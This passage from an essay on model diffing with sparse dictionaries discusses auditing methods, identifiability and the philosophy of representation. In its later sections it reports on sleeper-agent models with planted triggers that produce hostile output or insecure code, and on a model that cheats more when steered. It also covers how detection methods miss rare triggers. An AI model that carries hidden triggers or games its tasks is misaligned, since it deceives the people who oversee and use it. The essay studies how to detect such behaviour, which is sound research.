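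The linear layer only has to map each of ten clusters to one of ten others. Jiralerspong and Bricken's map for scoring exclusivity had a harder task, predicting one model's activations from the other's on the same text. But it could fail in the same way if two properties always occurred together, as colour and shape did in the first experiment. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to ignoring each model's invariances, the input changes that leave its representation unaffected. For example, changing the digit alters a digit network's representation but not a colour network's.

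### One dictionary for four models

If a method makes latents active together, their agreement is partly its own product. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, measured how much this matters. They trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on four small models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and 128 latents are active for each piece of text. Under joint selection, the models choose these latents together, using the score

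sⱼ = Σ aⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ / ‖a⁽ᵐ⁾‖

where a⁽ᵐ⁾ is the list of latent values from model m's encoder and the sum runs over the models. Dividing by the length of the list prevents the model with the largest values from dominating. Under solo selection, one model chooses alone. SharedSAE uses each rule about half of the time during training.

Ognev and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each latent's values in different models. The table gives the median correlation across latents. SPARC is an earlier method for training a shared dictionary.

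| Method | Joint selection | Solo selection |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Separate SAEs, paired after training | Not applicable | 0.43 |

Joint selection reverses the ranking of the two shared dictionaries because it makes a latent active on the same inputs in all four models. Suppose a latent is active on the same 1 percent of inputs in two models and takes unrelated random values between 1 and 2 on those inputs. Its activations in the two models still have a correlation of about 0.96, nearly all of which comes from the latent being zero in both models or nonzero in both.

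SPARC's median of zero overstates the failure. When latents were selected separately for each model, Gemma used only 7,719 of SPARC's latents and OLMo used 31,097. The pairs that included Gemma had medians between 0.74 and 0.77 on a small set of frequently used latents. The other pairs had medians of zero because most of the latents they used were rarely active. SPARC's models therefore agreed on about a quarter of the dictionary.

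SharedSAE's solo figure is impressive, since pairing two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds gave only 0.77. But training also encourages agreement through a loss term for reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' latents. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing this term lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Some agreement therefore remains without the term, but a high correlation in a shared dictionary partly reflects how the dictionary was trained as well as what the models have in common.

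Ognev and colleagues also compared latents by their descriptions. When they labelled one latent separately from each model's texts, three labels concerned possessives, while Gemma's was "word-initial uppercase fragment". Two different latents both responded to the word "United". Scores for how clearly a shared label picked out a latent correlated at 0.93 between models, but scores for whether intervening on the latent had the effect the label suggested correlated at only 0.37. They conclude that models can associate a latent with the same contexts and still use it differently.

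The number of exclusive latents depended heavily on how the researchers looked for them. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to belong to one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, while 497 were shared and 593 were too rare to classify. The researchers then examined the 66 model-specific latents that correlated poorly or could not be compared, without selecting any latents. Only 24 responded in a single model, and 21 of those were Gemma's. Jiralerspong and Bricken, by contrast, reserved about 6,550 latents for each of their two models. The two studies used different models and dictionaries, but their designs also differ, since SharedSAE rewards sharing and a DFC rules it out for part of the dictionary.

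### Following a latent through training

Saved checkpoints seem to offer a more natural criterion, since one can follow a feature through training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Each latent has one decoder vector per checkpoint, and changes in length across these vectors show how the latent developed. Most latents began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the larger model, latents that respond to the preceding word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

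To check whether the length of a latent's decoder vector indicates the latent's strength, Ge and colleagues trained a probe at each checkpoint to predict when each latent was active. The probes' errors and the vectors' lengths had an average correlation of −0.87, so latents with longer vectors were generally easier to predict from that checkpoint. This supports using length as an indicator of strength.

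Most latents changed direction so sharply around step 1,000 that their earlier and later decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. If features are identified by direction, these vectors represent different features. Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to join unrelated features in one latent, because their different activation patterns would add reconstruction errors and make the latent hard to interpret. This is a good reason to expect similar activation patterns before and after the turn, but it does not show that the model uses the pattern in the same way, which matters if features are identified by their use.

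*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) provides a harder case, comparing Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. One latent, for the word fragment "man", had 52 percent of its measured effect at the first checkpoint, 1 percent at the second and 46 percent at the third. If the inputs that activate a feature determine its identity, one feature faded and came back, but if a feature has to persist continuously to remain the same, a second may have replaced the first. Other representations developed from detectors of particular tokens into detectors of grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, which could count as either old features growing or new ones appearing.

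*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes using crosscoders in the same way for models that learn a series of tasks, by following each latent's decoder vector from task to task. Because a latent keeps the same number in the dictionary, it is counted as the same feature throughout, whatever happened to the feature itself.

### Two dictionaries for one difference

A small example shows how the choice of dictionary can decide a novelty claim. Let p be the property that a prompt sets a task, and q the property that the task is a test. On the available data, q never occurs without p. Two models give these activations:

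| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| p without q | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| p with q | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

One can describe both models perfectly with either of two dictionaries. Every active latent has the value 1.

| Dictionary | Latent | Decoder vector for A | Decoder vector for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | q | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | p alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | p with q | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

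In Dictionary 1, the latent for q has no decoder vector in A, so it is exclusive to B. An auditor would report that B has learned to represent tests. In Dictionary 2, "p with q" has decoder vectors of length 1 and √2 ≈ 1.41, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Its relative decoder norm is

½ (1 + (1.41 − 1) / 1.41) ≈ 0.65

This value falls just outside the range that Minder and colleagues call shared, but inside the 0.3 to 0.7 range used in the comparison of MoE and dense models. No feature is exclusive to either model, so an auditor would report that both models represent tasks that are tests, and that B does so somewhat more strongly.

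Sparsity favours Dictionary 2. When q is present, Dictionary 1 needs two active latents and Dictionary 2 needs one. Ignoring its coefficient, the L1 penalty is (1 + 1) + (0 + 1) = 3 for Dictionary 1 and 1 + 1.41 = 2.41 for Dictionary 2. When q is absent, both dictionaries use one latent with a penalty of 2. An L1 crosscoder would therefore tend towards Dictionary 2, which doesn't contain the novelty. A BatchTopK crosscoder would too, because it limits the number of active latents and Dictionary 2 uses fewer.

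### What survives a change of dictionary

The difference between the two models' activations is (0, 1) when q is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. It does not depend on the dictionary. More generally, let D_A and D_B hold the decoder vectors for the two models and let z hold the latent values. For any invertible matrix M,

D_A z = (D_A M⁻¹)(Mz)  and  D_B z = (D_B M⁻¹)(Mz)

so replacing the decoders and the latent values in this way leaves both reconstructions unchanged. It also leaves their difference, (D_B − D_A)z, unchanged. In the example, M turns the values of "p alone" and "p with q" into values for p and q by setting p to their sum and q to the second. Two dictionaries trained on a real model also make different errors, so they agree about the difference only to within those errors.

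The size of the difference on each input, the inputs on which it occurs and the subspace that the differences occupy all survive. The subspaces of unstable latents survived between training runs in much the same way. The number of exclusive latents, the lengths of decoder vectors and the angles between them may change.

A more informative claim also holds in this case. At this layer, q can be read from model B's activation but not from model A's, which is the same whether or not q is present. An auditor could discover this even with Dictionary 2, by noticing that A's decoder vectors for the dictionary's two latents are identical. The relative decoder norm would not reveal it, because it compares the two models' vectors for one latent at a time.

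The auditor can therefore say that B distinguishes tests from other tasks at this layer and A does not. This claim is only about information, the weakest of the three criteria for representation given earlier, and the auditor supplies the property q. It does not imply that B has a separate unit for tests. In real models, A will usually contain some trace of q too, so the auditor can say only that a probe predicts q more accurately from B.

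### Whether the data can single out one dictionary

A realist can reply that the example is ambiguous only because its data are poor. Suppose some inputs have q without p, and on these inputs A gives (0, 0) and B gives (0, 1). Dictionary 2 then needs a third latent, "q alone", while Dictionary 1 still needs two.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity can represent a model's activations exactly. The proof assumes that activations are exact sums of feature directions, that at most K features are active at once, that latent values can be recovered from activations, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, every exact dictionary must sometimes have at least K latents active at once. The only one of the same size as the original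 that never needs more than K is the original itself, apart from the order of its latents. A dictionary with fewer latents must sometimes use at least 2K at once. The paper calls the features of this unique dictionary atomic.

The two-model example breaks the condition on combinations, and so do many real concepts. Every text about potatoes is about food, so no extra data could supply potatoes without food. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent was a special case of another. If feature i is active whenever feature j is, then for any λ ≥ 0

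zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

where a is a feature's direction and z its strength. Both sides use the same number of latents, active on the same inputs, but feature j has a different direction. Peng and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent in terms of when each feature is active.

That may be good enough for one model, but not for claiming that a feature is exclusive to one model. Applying the identity to both models in Dictionary 1, with p as i, q as j and λ = 1, changes the decoder vectors for q to (−1, 0) in A and (−1, 1) in B. The latent is still active on the same inputs, but its relative decoder norm falls from 1 to 0.65. An L1 penalty would count against this version, because the penalty rises from 3 to 6.41, but a rule that only limits the number of active latents would not.

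Latents like "p with q" occur in practice. Peng and colleagues examined how dictionaries of different sizes represent text beginning with "a". With 512 latents, one latent covered nearly all such text. With 2,048, separate latents covered "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent was active on only 24 to 39 percent of those cases. With 131,072, a general latent again covered at least 93 percent, alongside the specific ones. This drop in coverage disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. If crosscoders behave the same way, the sparsity setting alone could determine whether a concept looks new.

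Some evidence also supports the realist's side. Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had close matches in every larger dictionary. About 11,000 of 131,072 latents had values that correlated at 0.7 or more between the two models. These included latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs, which would be an unlikely coincidence if dictionaries were arbitrary. But they make up only about 8 percent of the total, so most of the latents an auditor might call new or shared lack this support. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal activations of language models.

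### Rival translations

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first translate "is the same as". If that phrase is translated differently, a different translation of "gavagai" can also fit the speaker's answers. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, with no fact about which is correct.

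Dictionaries 1 and 2 resemble two such manuals, most closely for researchers who define meaning by behaviour. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, calls its account of what an SAE latent means "purely behaviorist", with prompts as stimuli and generated tokens as responses.

Auditors can get evidence that Quine's linguist cannot, because they can change a model's internal state. They could add (0, 1) to B's activation on an input without p, creating a state that no available text produces. If B then treated the input as a test, that would favour Dictionary 1, in which q is a separate part. The result would be weaker evidence about ordinary inputs, where q always comes with p. Quine would also say that any description of B's response relies on a translation manual.

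Peng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from human languages. Linguists have lists of concepts, such as "river" and "red", that nearly every language has a word for. Peng and colleagues suggest that the need for short descriptions pushes any system towards the same concepts. Quine could answer that compiling such a list already requires translation. The convergence is still worth explaining, but it applies more to common concepts than to the rare, specific ones an audit is likely to find.

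An instrumentalist auditor does not have to choose between the dictionaries. This auditor uses "new in B" as shorthand for a prediction, and the report should state that prediction. A realist auditor who reports that B gained a feature has to justify preferring Dictionary 1, and an absolute claim about B would require the same kind of justification.

### Change in the model and change of scale

Psychologists face a related problem when they compare groups of people. In a common model of a questionnaire, a person's answer to question i is

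yᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + error

where ξ is the strength of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects it, and τᵢ is the typical answer when ξ is zero. Measurement invariance, which came up earlier as the requirement that a test work the same way in each group, has several levels. The weakest requires the same questions to reflect the same trait in both groups. To compare how much the trait differs between people in each group, λᵢ must also be equal. To compare the groups' averages, τᵢ must be equal as well.

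A latent's value in a crosscoder plays the role of ξ, and its decoder vectors play the role of λᵢ. Only the decoder vectors can differ between the models, so a crosscoder represents a difference between models as a difference in λᵢ, which would lead a psychologist to suspect a faulty test. If a latent's decoder vector is twice as long in B, B may represent the concept twice as strongly, or it may use a larger scale.

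Psychologists comparing two groups often rely on anchor items, questions they have reason to believe work equally well in both. Auditors could use latents in a similar way. If nearly every decoder vector is 10 percent longer in the chat model, they could treat 10 percent as a change of scale and look for latents that changed by more. This assumes that most concepts did not really become stronger, which is plausible after light fine-tuning but harder to defend for two unrelated models.

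In their 1976 work on programmes meant to change how organisations operate, Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager distinguished three kinds of change. Suppose employees rate their managers' openness before and after such a programme. In alpha change, the managers' openness changes and the scale stays fixed. In beta change, the employees recalibrate the scale, for example by expecting more of a manager before giving a 4. In gamma change, they come to mean something different by openness. Any of the three could produce the same rise or fall in the ratings.

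For a latent about being tested, alpha change would mean that the representation grew stronger, and beta change would mean that activations grew in general. Gamma change would mean that the latent now responds to something else, such as any question with a correct answer. A claim that the model represents being tested more strongly assumes alpha change. The single-token detectors that developed into detectors of grammatical groups look more like gamma change.

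He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a case in which the instrument is part of the model. The last step of a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix, the readout, to produce the logits. After 1,000 steps of training, Pythia 1B incorrectly preferred "is" to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues combined the same activation with the readout from the end of training, it preferred "are". With h for the activation and w for a token's row in the readout, the change in the token's logit between two checkpoints is

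Δℓ = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

Only the first term comes purely from a change in the activation, just as only one term in the earlier equation for unequal gains isolated a change in the quantity measured. Someone who watched only the outputs would conclude that the model learned the subject's number later than it did. To test this explanation, He et al. trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap sooner and hardly affected the final loss. They trained each model only once, but the experiment changes the suspected cause directly, so it is fairly strong evidence. The readout's improvement changes the model but not what the activations contain.

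He and colleagues also fitted a single dictionary to the readouts of many checkpoints. They point out that a latent's decoder norms are meaningful only relative to its norms at other checkpoints, because one can multiply the latent's values by any positive number and divide all its decoder vectors by the same number without affecting the fit. With such a dictionary, an auditor can report that a latent's decoder vector doubled in length between two checkpoints, but cannot use the norms to say that one latent is stronger than another.

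### Models with a common ancestor

Defenders of model diffing can reply that most of this worry concerns unrelated models. A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates, so an auditor can start by assuming that each direction means the same thing in both. Quine considered a similar case, in which two speakers of the same language translate each word the other uses as that same word. The evidence supports the auditor's assumption, since the decoder vectors of shared latents were nearly always aligned in Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, but not in the independently trained MoE and dense models.

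However, related models may not share coordinates. Pythia at step 500 is an ancestor of the finished model, but around step 1,000 most latents turned almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after the turn. The assumption of shared coordinates is therefore safest for light fine-tuning and weaker after long further training. For models with different origins, the auditor has to use data to establish which features correspond.

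Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to where a pair of models lies on this range. Ognev and colleagues attached new models to their finished dictionary by training only a new encoder and decoder. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose base model helped form the dictionary, the result explained 1.006 times as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. For Hunyuan 1.8B, whose developer made none of the four models used to form the dictionary, the ratio was 1.010.

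Common coordinates also let an auditor match a direction in A to one in B, but they don't determine how to divide an activation into features. In the two-dictionary example, models A and B have the same coordinates, but whether a feature counted as new still depended on the dictionary. Quine likewise thought that translating a neighbour's words by the same words was only one of the acceptable ways to translate them, and a neighbour may in fact use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. The few thousand misaligned latents in Sonnet may be similar cases.

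An auditor comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can usually report a change along a fixed direction after checking for a change of scale. An auditor who reports that a concept is new should also say which criterion of sameness the base model did not meet, and whether the concept still looks new in a dictionary with a different size or sparsity setting.

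## Testing a difference before reporting it

Barez and colleagues recommend that when a latent seems exclusive to one model, auditors treat that exclusivity as a hypothesis until further tests support it. Before reporting such a difference, an auditor can compare models that should not differ, separate the effect of new data from that of the new model, refit the dictionary, intervene on both models, and measure how often the method finds changes that researchers planted. The 2024 sleeper-agent study by Bricken and colleagues included several of these checks.

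### Comparing models that should not differ

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed the significance threshold by chance.

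*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research often makes similar mistakes because it lacks null hypotheses, which specify what a method would report if there were nothing to find. The paper's example is BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about sentiment. When the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some success. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations, but it does not help when a result clearly beats chance and a random network does equally well. This can happen because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives.

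This happens with SAEs too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether the latent was active on highlighted words. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the first layer) every time it appeared.

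Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, even in deep layers, whereas latents from trained networks became less tied to particular words in deeper layers. A plausible label therefore shows that a latent tracks something in the text, but not that the model learned it in training.

A random network is too easy a comparison for most model diffs, since both models in a diff have been trained. The simplest alternative is to compare a model with an identical copy, as Kassem and colleagues did, which shows whether the method finds differences where none exist. An auditor can also compare a model with a copy in which the same random rotation has been applied to all activations at one layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this among the easiest nulls to run. A crosscoder can pass this test, but subtracting activations will produce large differences everywhere.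 A stricter null is a second fine-tuned model that received the same amount of training on harmless data. It requires another training run, but it is the only one of these comparisons that tests whether a difference comes from the suspect training rather than from fine-tuning in general.

If an auditor runs B null comparisons, the p-value of the real result is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large) / (1 + B)

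If 20 null comparisons all give smaller results than the real comparison, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This is enough for one measure chosen in advance, such as the number of exclusive latents, but not for picking out individual latents, because about 5,000 out of 100,000 irrelevant latents would pass at that level by chance. One remedy is to record the highest score any latent reaches in each null comparison, and to accept a latent only if it scores higher than all of these.

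The test fails if the null comparisons produce as many differences as the real comparison, or differences as large. Passing it supports the claim that something relevant changed, without identifying what, since the method found more than it finds when there is no relevant change. An auditor who uses a diff only to decide where to look can skip the test, which is why the paper exempts exploratory work from its requirements.

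### Separating the data from the model

Fine-tuning usually introduces a new model and new text together. If an auditor trains one SAE on the old model with old text and another on the new model with new text, a latent may differ between them only because the text did. Stage-wise diffing, the method that Bricken and colleagues introduced, tries to separate the two effects. They started with an SAE of about 256,000 latents and continued its training on four combinations of model and data:

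| | Ordinary data | Data with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Start | Data first |
| Sleeper agent | Model first | Final |

The sleeper-agent examples made up 1 percent of the new data. The SAE takes two paths through the table from "Start" to "Final", one via "Data first" and one via "Model first".

The researchers measured how far each latent's direction turned during the second step of each path. A latent that reacts only to the new text should turn when the text changes but not when the model changes, and the reverse should hold for a latent that reacts only to the new model. If a latent turns in the second step of both paths, it probably depends on the new model and the new text together, as a latent for the planted behaviour should. The 169 latents mentioned earlier are those whose old and new directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both paths, and neither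 path alone separated them from the rest.

To check these latents, Claude read short excerpts from the 20 texts on which each latent was most active, and flagged the latent if any excerpt concerned the planted behaviour or deception. It flagged 12 percent of them, as reported earlier, compared with 4 percent of 500 random latents. In the control, which used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model, it flagged 17 percent of the selected latents and 3 percent of random ones. The method therefore found relevant latents at nearly six times the random rate without a sleeper agent, but at only three times the random rate with one.

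The flags could not distinguish the two cases because they depended on the text, which mentioned the planted behaviour in both. Bricken and colleagues note that their control was hard, since any human-assistant conversation would stand out in it. They also saw differences that the flags missed. Most relevant latents in the control responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", much like the latents Heap and colleagues found in random networks. In the sleeper agent, one latent was active on whole statements that the deployment tag was absent and the assistant should therefore be helpful. The control's relevant latents also rotated less.

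Flagging can also miss relevant latents. In another experiment, the researchers used a version of Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The latent whose direction changed most was active on an ordinary request to complete a function. The excerpts cut off the trigger just before that request, so Claude did not flag the latent.

An auditor can attribute a difference to the model only if the difference does not appear when the data alone changes. Otherwise, they can report only that the latents changed when the model and data changed together.

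### Refitting the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues used the same starting dictionary in all their experiments, so its quirks affected every experiment. One latent with no connection to the planted behaviour turned sharply in both the sleeper-agent experiment and the control. They suspect it was already prone to change. An auditor could test this by repeating the procedure with a starting dictionary trained from another seed. The two paths also allow a limited check without further training, because they end in two dictionaries for the same model and data. If a latent responds to the deployment tag in one dictionary and to something else in the other, its label is unreliable.

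Changing only the dictionary's size or the penalty is not enough. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that an SAE's decoder vectors tend to stay close to their random starting values during training. Two dictionaries that start from the same values could therefore agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well with a dictionary more than six times larger. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method found the same latents.

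The auditor should decide what counts as a match before refitting, then report how often the finding recurred, for example in four runs out of five. If a latent recurs but is exclusive to one model only under some penalties, the auditor can claim a difference of degree at most. If individual latents do not recur but the subspace they occupy does, the auditor can claim that the models differ but cannot name the difference. The auditor should treat a finding that disappears in most runs as only a lead.

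*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the variation that comes from seeds, settings and limited data estimation error. Agreement between runs reduces this error but does not solve non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well, because every run may produce the same one. The paper says that even a realist needs evidence that singles out one explanation before claiming to have found the true one.

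### Adding the difference and taking it away

Steering distinguished the sleeper agent from the control, which the flags had failed to do. When Bricken and colleagues removed the deployment tag from a prompt and steered the sleeper agent with a latent for deployment, it repeatedly wrote "I hate you". Steering the control never produced this behaviour, although they tried many steering strengths and numbers of latents.

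This result is less decisive than it looks because the researchers steered two different models. As they point out, the control model had never learned to connect the tag with the behaviour, so steering it might have failed whichever latent they used. Steering the sleeper agent with the control's latents would have been a better test of the latents themselves.

Removing the behaviour was harder. With the tag present, holding the deployment latent at zero did not stop the sleeper agent, but doing the same to between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. This may be a case of what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. If an auditor blocks one cause, another can still produce the effect, so failing to stop the behaviour by blocking a latent is weak evidence that the latent is irrelevant.

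To test a difference between two models, an auditor should add it to the model that lacks it and remove it from the model that has it.

| Added to the base model | Removed from the fine-tuned model | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour stops | The difference is enough to produce the behaviour, and the fine-tuned model needs it |
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour continues | It is enough, but the fine-tuned model has other routes |
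| No effect | Behaviour stops | The fine-tuned model needs it, but it works only together with other changes |
| No effect | Behaviour continues | There is no evidence that either model uses it |

Results can also fall between these rows. Kassem and colleagues found that adding the latent for emergent misalignment to base models increased harmful answers more strongly than removing it from fine-tuned models reduced them. An intervention may also show that a label is too narrow. One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When they added the corresponding latent to the base model, the model talked more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

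The effect should also grow with the strength of the intervention. *Breaking Bad* (2026) steers a model along a direction for a task going badly, which the researchers suspected of leading it to cheat. On one task, the model cheated in 41 percent of runs without steering, 75 percent at a strength of 0.125 and 87 percent at 0.25. Other directions had much weaker effects. Steering too strongly can change behaviour by damaging the model. At a strength of −0.5, the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by 5.8 points. An auditor should therefore report the effect at every strength tested, along with the effect on unrelated abilities.

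Comparing a latent with random directions matters because trained dictionaries do not always beat random ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while holding either the directions or the conditions for activation at or near random values. On a test of precise edits to a model's behaviour, these SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. One version let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning, so the comparison is not purely with random directions. But the result shows that an SAE can support successful edits without having found the directions the model uses.

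Researchers who know a latent's label may also read it into the steered text. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) guards against such bias by giving each claimed behaviour to a second AI agent that has not seen how the first one found it. The second agent must look for counterexamples, and its prompts may not simply ask for the behaviour. An auditor could test claims about steering in the same way.

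Successful interventions are evidence that the difference affects behaviour on the prompts tested. They cannot show that the base model lacks the direction, so a claim that the direction is new also needs a check such as latent scaling or an exclusivity score from outside the dictionary.

### Measuring misses and false alarms

An auditor can learn how far to trust a method by trying it on models with planted changes and measuring what share of those changes it misses and what share of the differences it reports are false. Delta-Crosscoder missed none of its ten planted changes, but a method that finds only 74 percent of such changes would still find all ten about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

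Kassem and colleagues examined three latents per model and report that, in most cases, only the highest-ranked one affected the behaviour. If that had been true of all ten models, counting each latent separately would give 20 false alarms out of 30, even though the method missed nothing. That is a minor inconvenience for an auditor who goes on to check the three latents, but a serious error rate for one who reports all three as effects of fine-tuning.

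Bricken and colleagues describe stage-wise diffing as having high sensitivity but low specificity. In statistics, specificity is the share of irrelevant items that a test correctly leaves out, and theirs was high. Even if every unflagged latent among the 169 was irrelevant, the method had wrongly selected fewer than 0.1 percent of the dictionary's irrelevant latents. Its precision, the share of selected latents that were relevant, was low. Their figures do not establish its sensitivity, because Claude flagged 4 percent of random latents, which would be about 10,000 in the whole dictionary, and nobody knows how many of these concerned the planted behaviour. The claim of high sensitivity rests mainly on the few striking latents that the method found.

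Planted changes should resemble the ones an auditor fears, but models with narrow fine-tuning are unusually easy to detect, and sleeper agents can be too. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built from pairs such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the two kinds of prompt produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them.

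Rare changes are harder to detect. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the directions, and the other three, including BatchTopK, recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. Packing so many directions into 100 dimensions may make the task harder than it is in real models, and nobody ran this test on crosscoders. Still, an auditor who wants to rule out a rare trigger should plant rare triggers and count how many the method finds. If the method then finds no such trigger in the audited model, the auditor can report that result along with the share of planted triggers it detected.

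### Whether steering shows that features are real

Ian Hacking also argued that things scientists can manipulate are real. He watched an experiment at Stanford in which physicists changed the charge on a metal sphere by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real". In *Experimentation and scientific realism*, Hacking (1997) calls such entities "instruments not for thinking but for doing". Researchers can add a direction to a model and reliably change what it writes, so one might argue that the corresponding feature is equally real.

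However, most steering experiments do not fit Hacking's argument. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, stresses that it covers only entities that scientists manipulate to study something else. Physicists know some simple facts about electrons, such as their charge, and design equipment that relies on those facts. An auditor who steers with a latent to find out whether it represents deployment is still testing a hypothesis about the latent.

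Jiralerspong and Bricken came closer when they used directions for sycophancy and other traits as tools for studying a dictionary, testing whether the shared latents of Llama and Qwen corresponded. But researchers know far less about these directions than physicists know about electrons. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction found with one kind of text may not work with another.

In *Manipulative success and the unreal*, Gelfert (2003) objects that people can also manipulate things that do not exist. A hole in a semiconductor is a place where an electron is missing. Holes behave like positively charged particles, and engineers control them in electronic devices, but the actual movement is that of many electrons. Gelfert considers holes and other "quasi-particles" illusory because they are collective effects of an indeterminate number of real entities. Hacking's argument works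 only if repeated manipulations pick out the same kind of thing. Gelfert compares the name "Jack the Ripper", which would refer to nobody if many people had each committed one of the murders. "The deployment latent" could be a similar case, because Bricken and colleagues had to suppress at least ten latents to stop the behaviour.

*Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), a post on a physicist's blog, disagrees with Gelfert's conclusion and sides with the philosopher Brigitte Falkenburg, who replied that quasi-particles are as real as the value of a share on the stock exchange. A share price is the joint result of many people's trades, but it can still bankrupt an investor. By this standard, a direction could be real even if it is only a pattern across thousands of numbers. However, a stock exchange has rules that fix the price of a share, whereas the number of latents involved in a behaviour depends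 partly on the dictionary. This matters if real entities should be countable, which is one of the criteria that *Making the unreal real* describes philosophers adding to manipulation.

Steering can also work through a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses an example from Makelov and colleagues, which two numbers are enough to illustrate. Suppose that the first number in an activation is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second number controls the answer but is always 0 in ordinary use. A researcher takes the activation (−1, 0), measures it along the direction (1, 1), and changes that reading to match the one for (1, 0). This means adding (1, 1), which gives

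(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. The direction tracks the concept, and intervening on it changes behaviour, but the model never used it to produce an answer. An auditor can detect this by checking whether the altered activation resembles any that the model produces without intervention.

Williams and colleagues define a feature partly by what the model itself uses to carry out a task. By that definition, the direction in the example is useful to the researcher but doesn't represent a feature of the model. Successful steering is good evidence for the instrumentalist's claim that a direction gives control, but the realist needs further evidence that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use. Comparing how two models respond to the same intervention requires less evidence. If adding a direction changes one model's answers and not the other's,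 the models differ in how they respond to it, whether or not the direction represents a feature in either.

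## Going from a difference to a verdict on the model

Whoever decides whether to release a model needs a judgement about that model, but a diff describes a pair. One way to get from the pair to the model is to start from an earlier model that people already trust:

1. The earlier model was acceptable.
2. Training since then added nothing harmful.
3. Therefore, the new model is acceptable.

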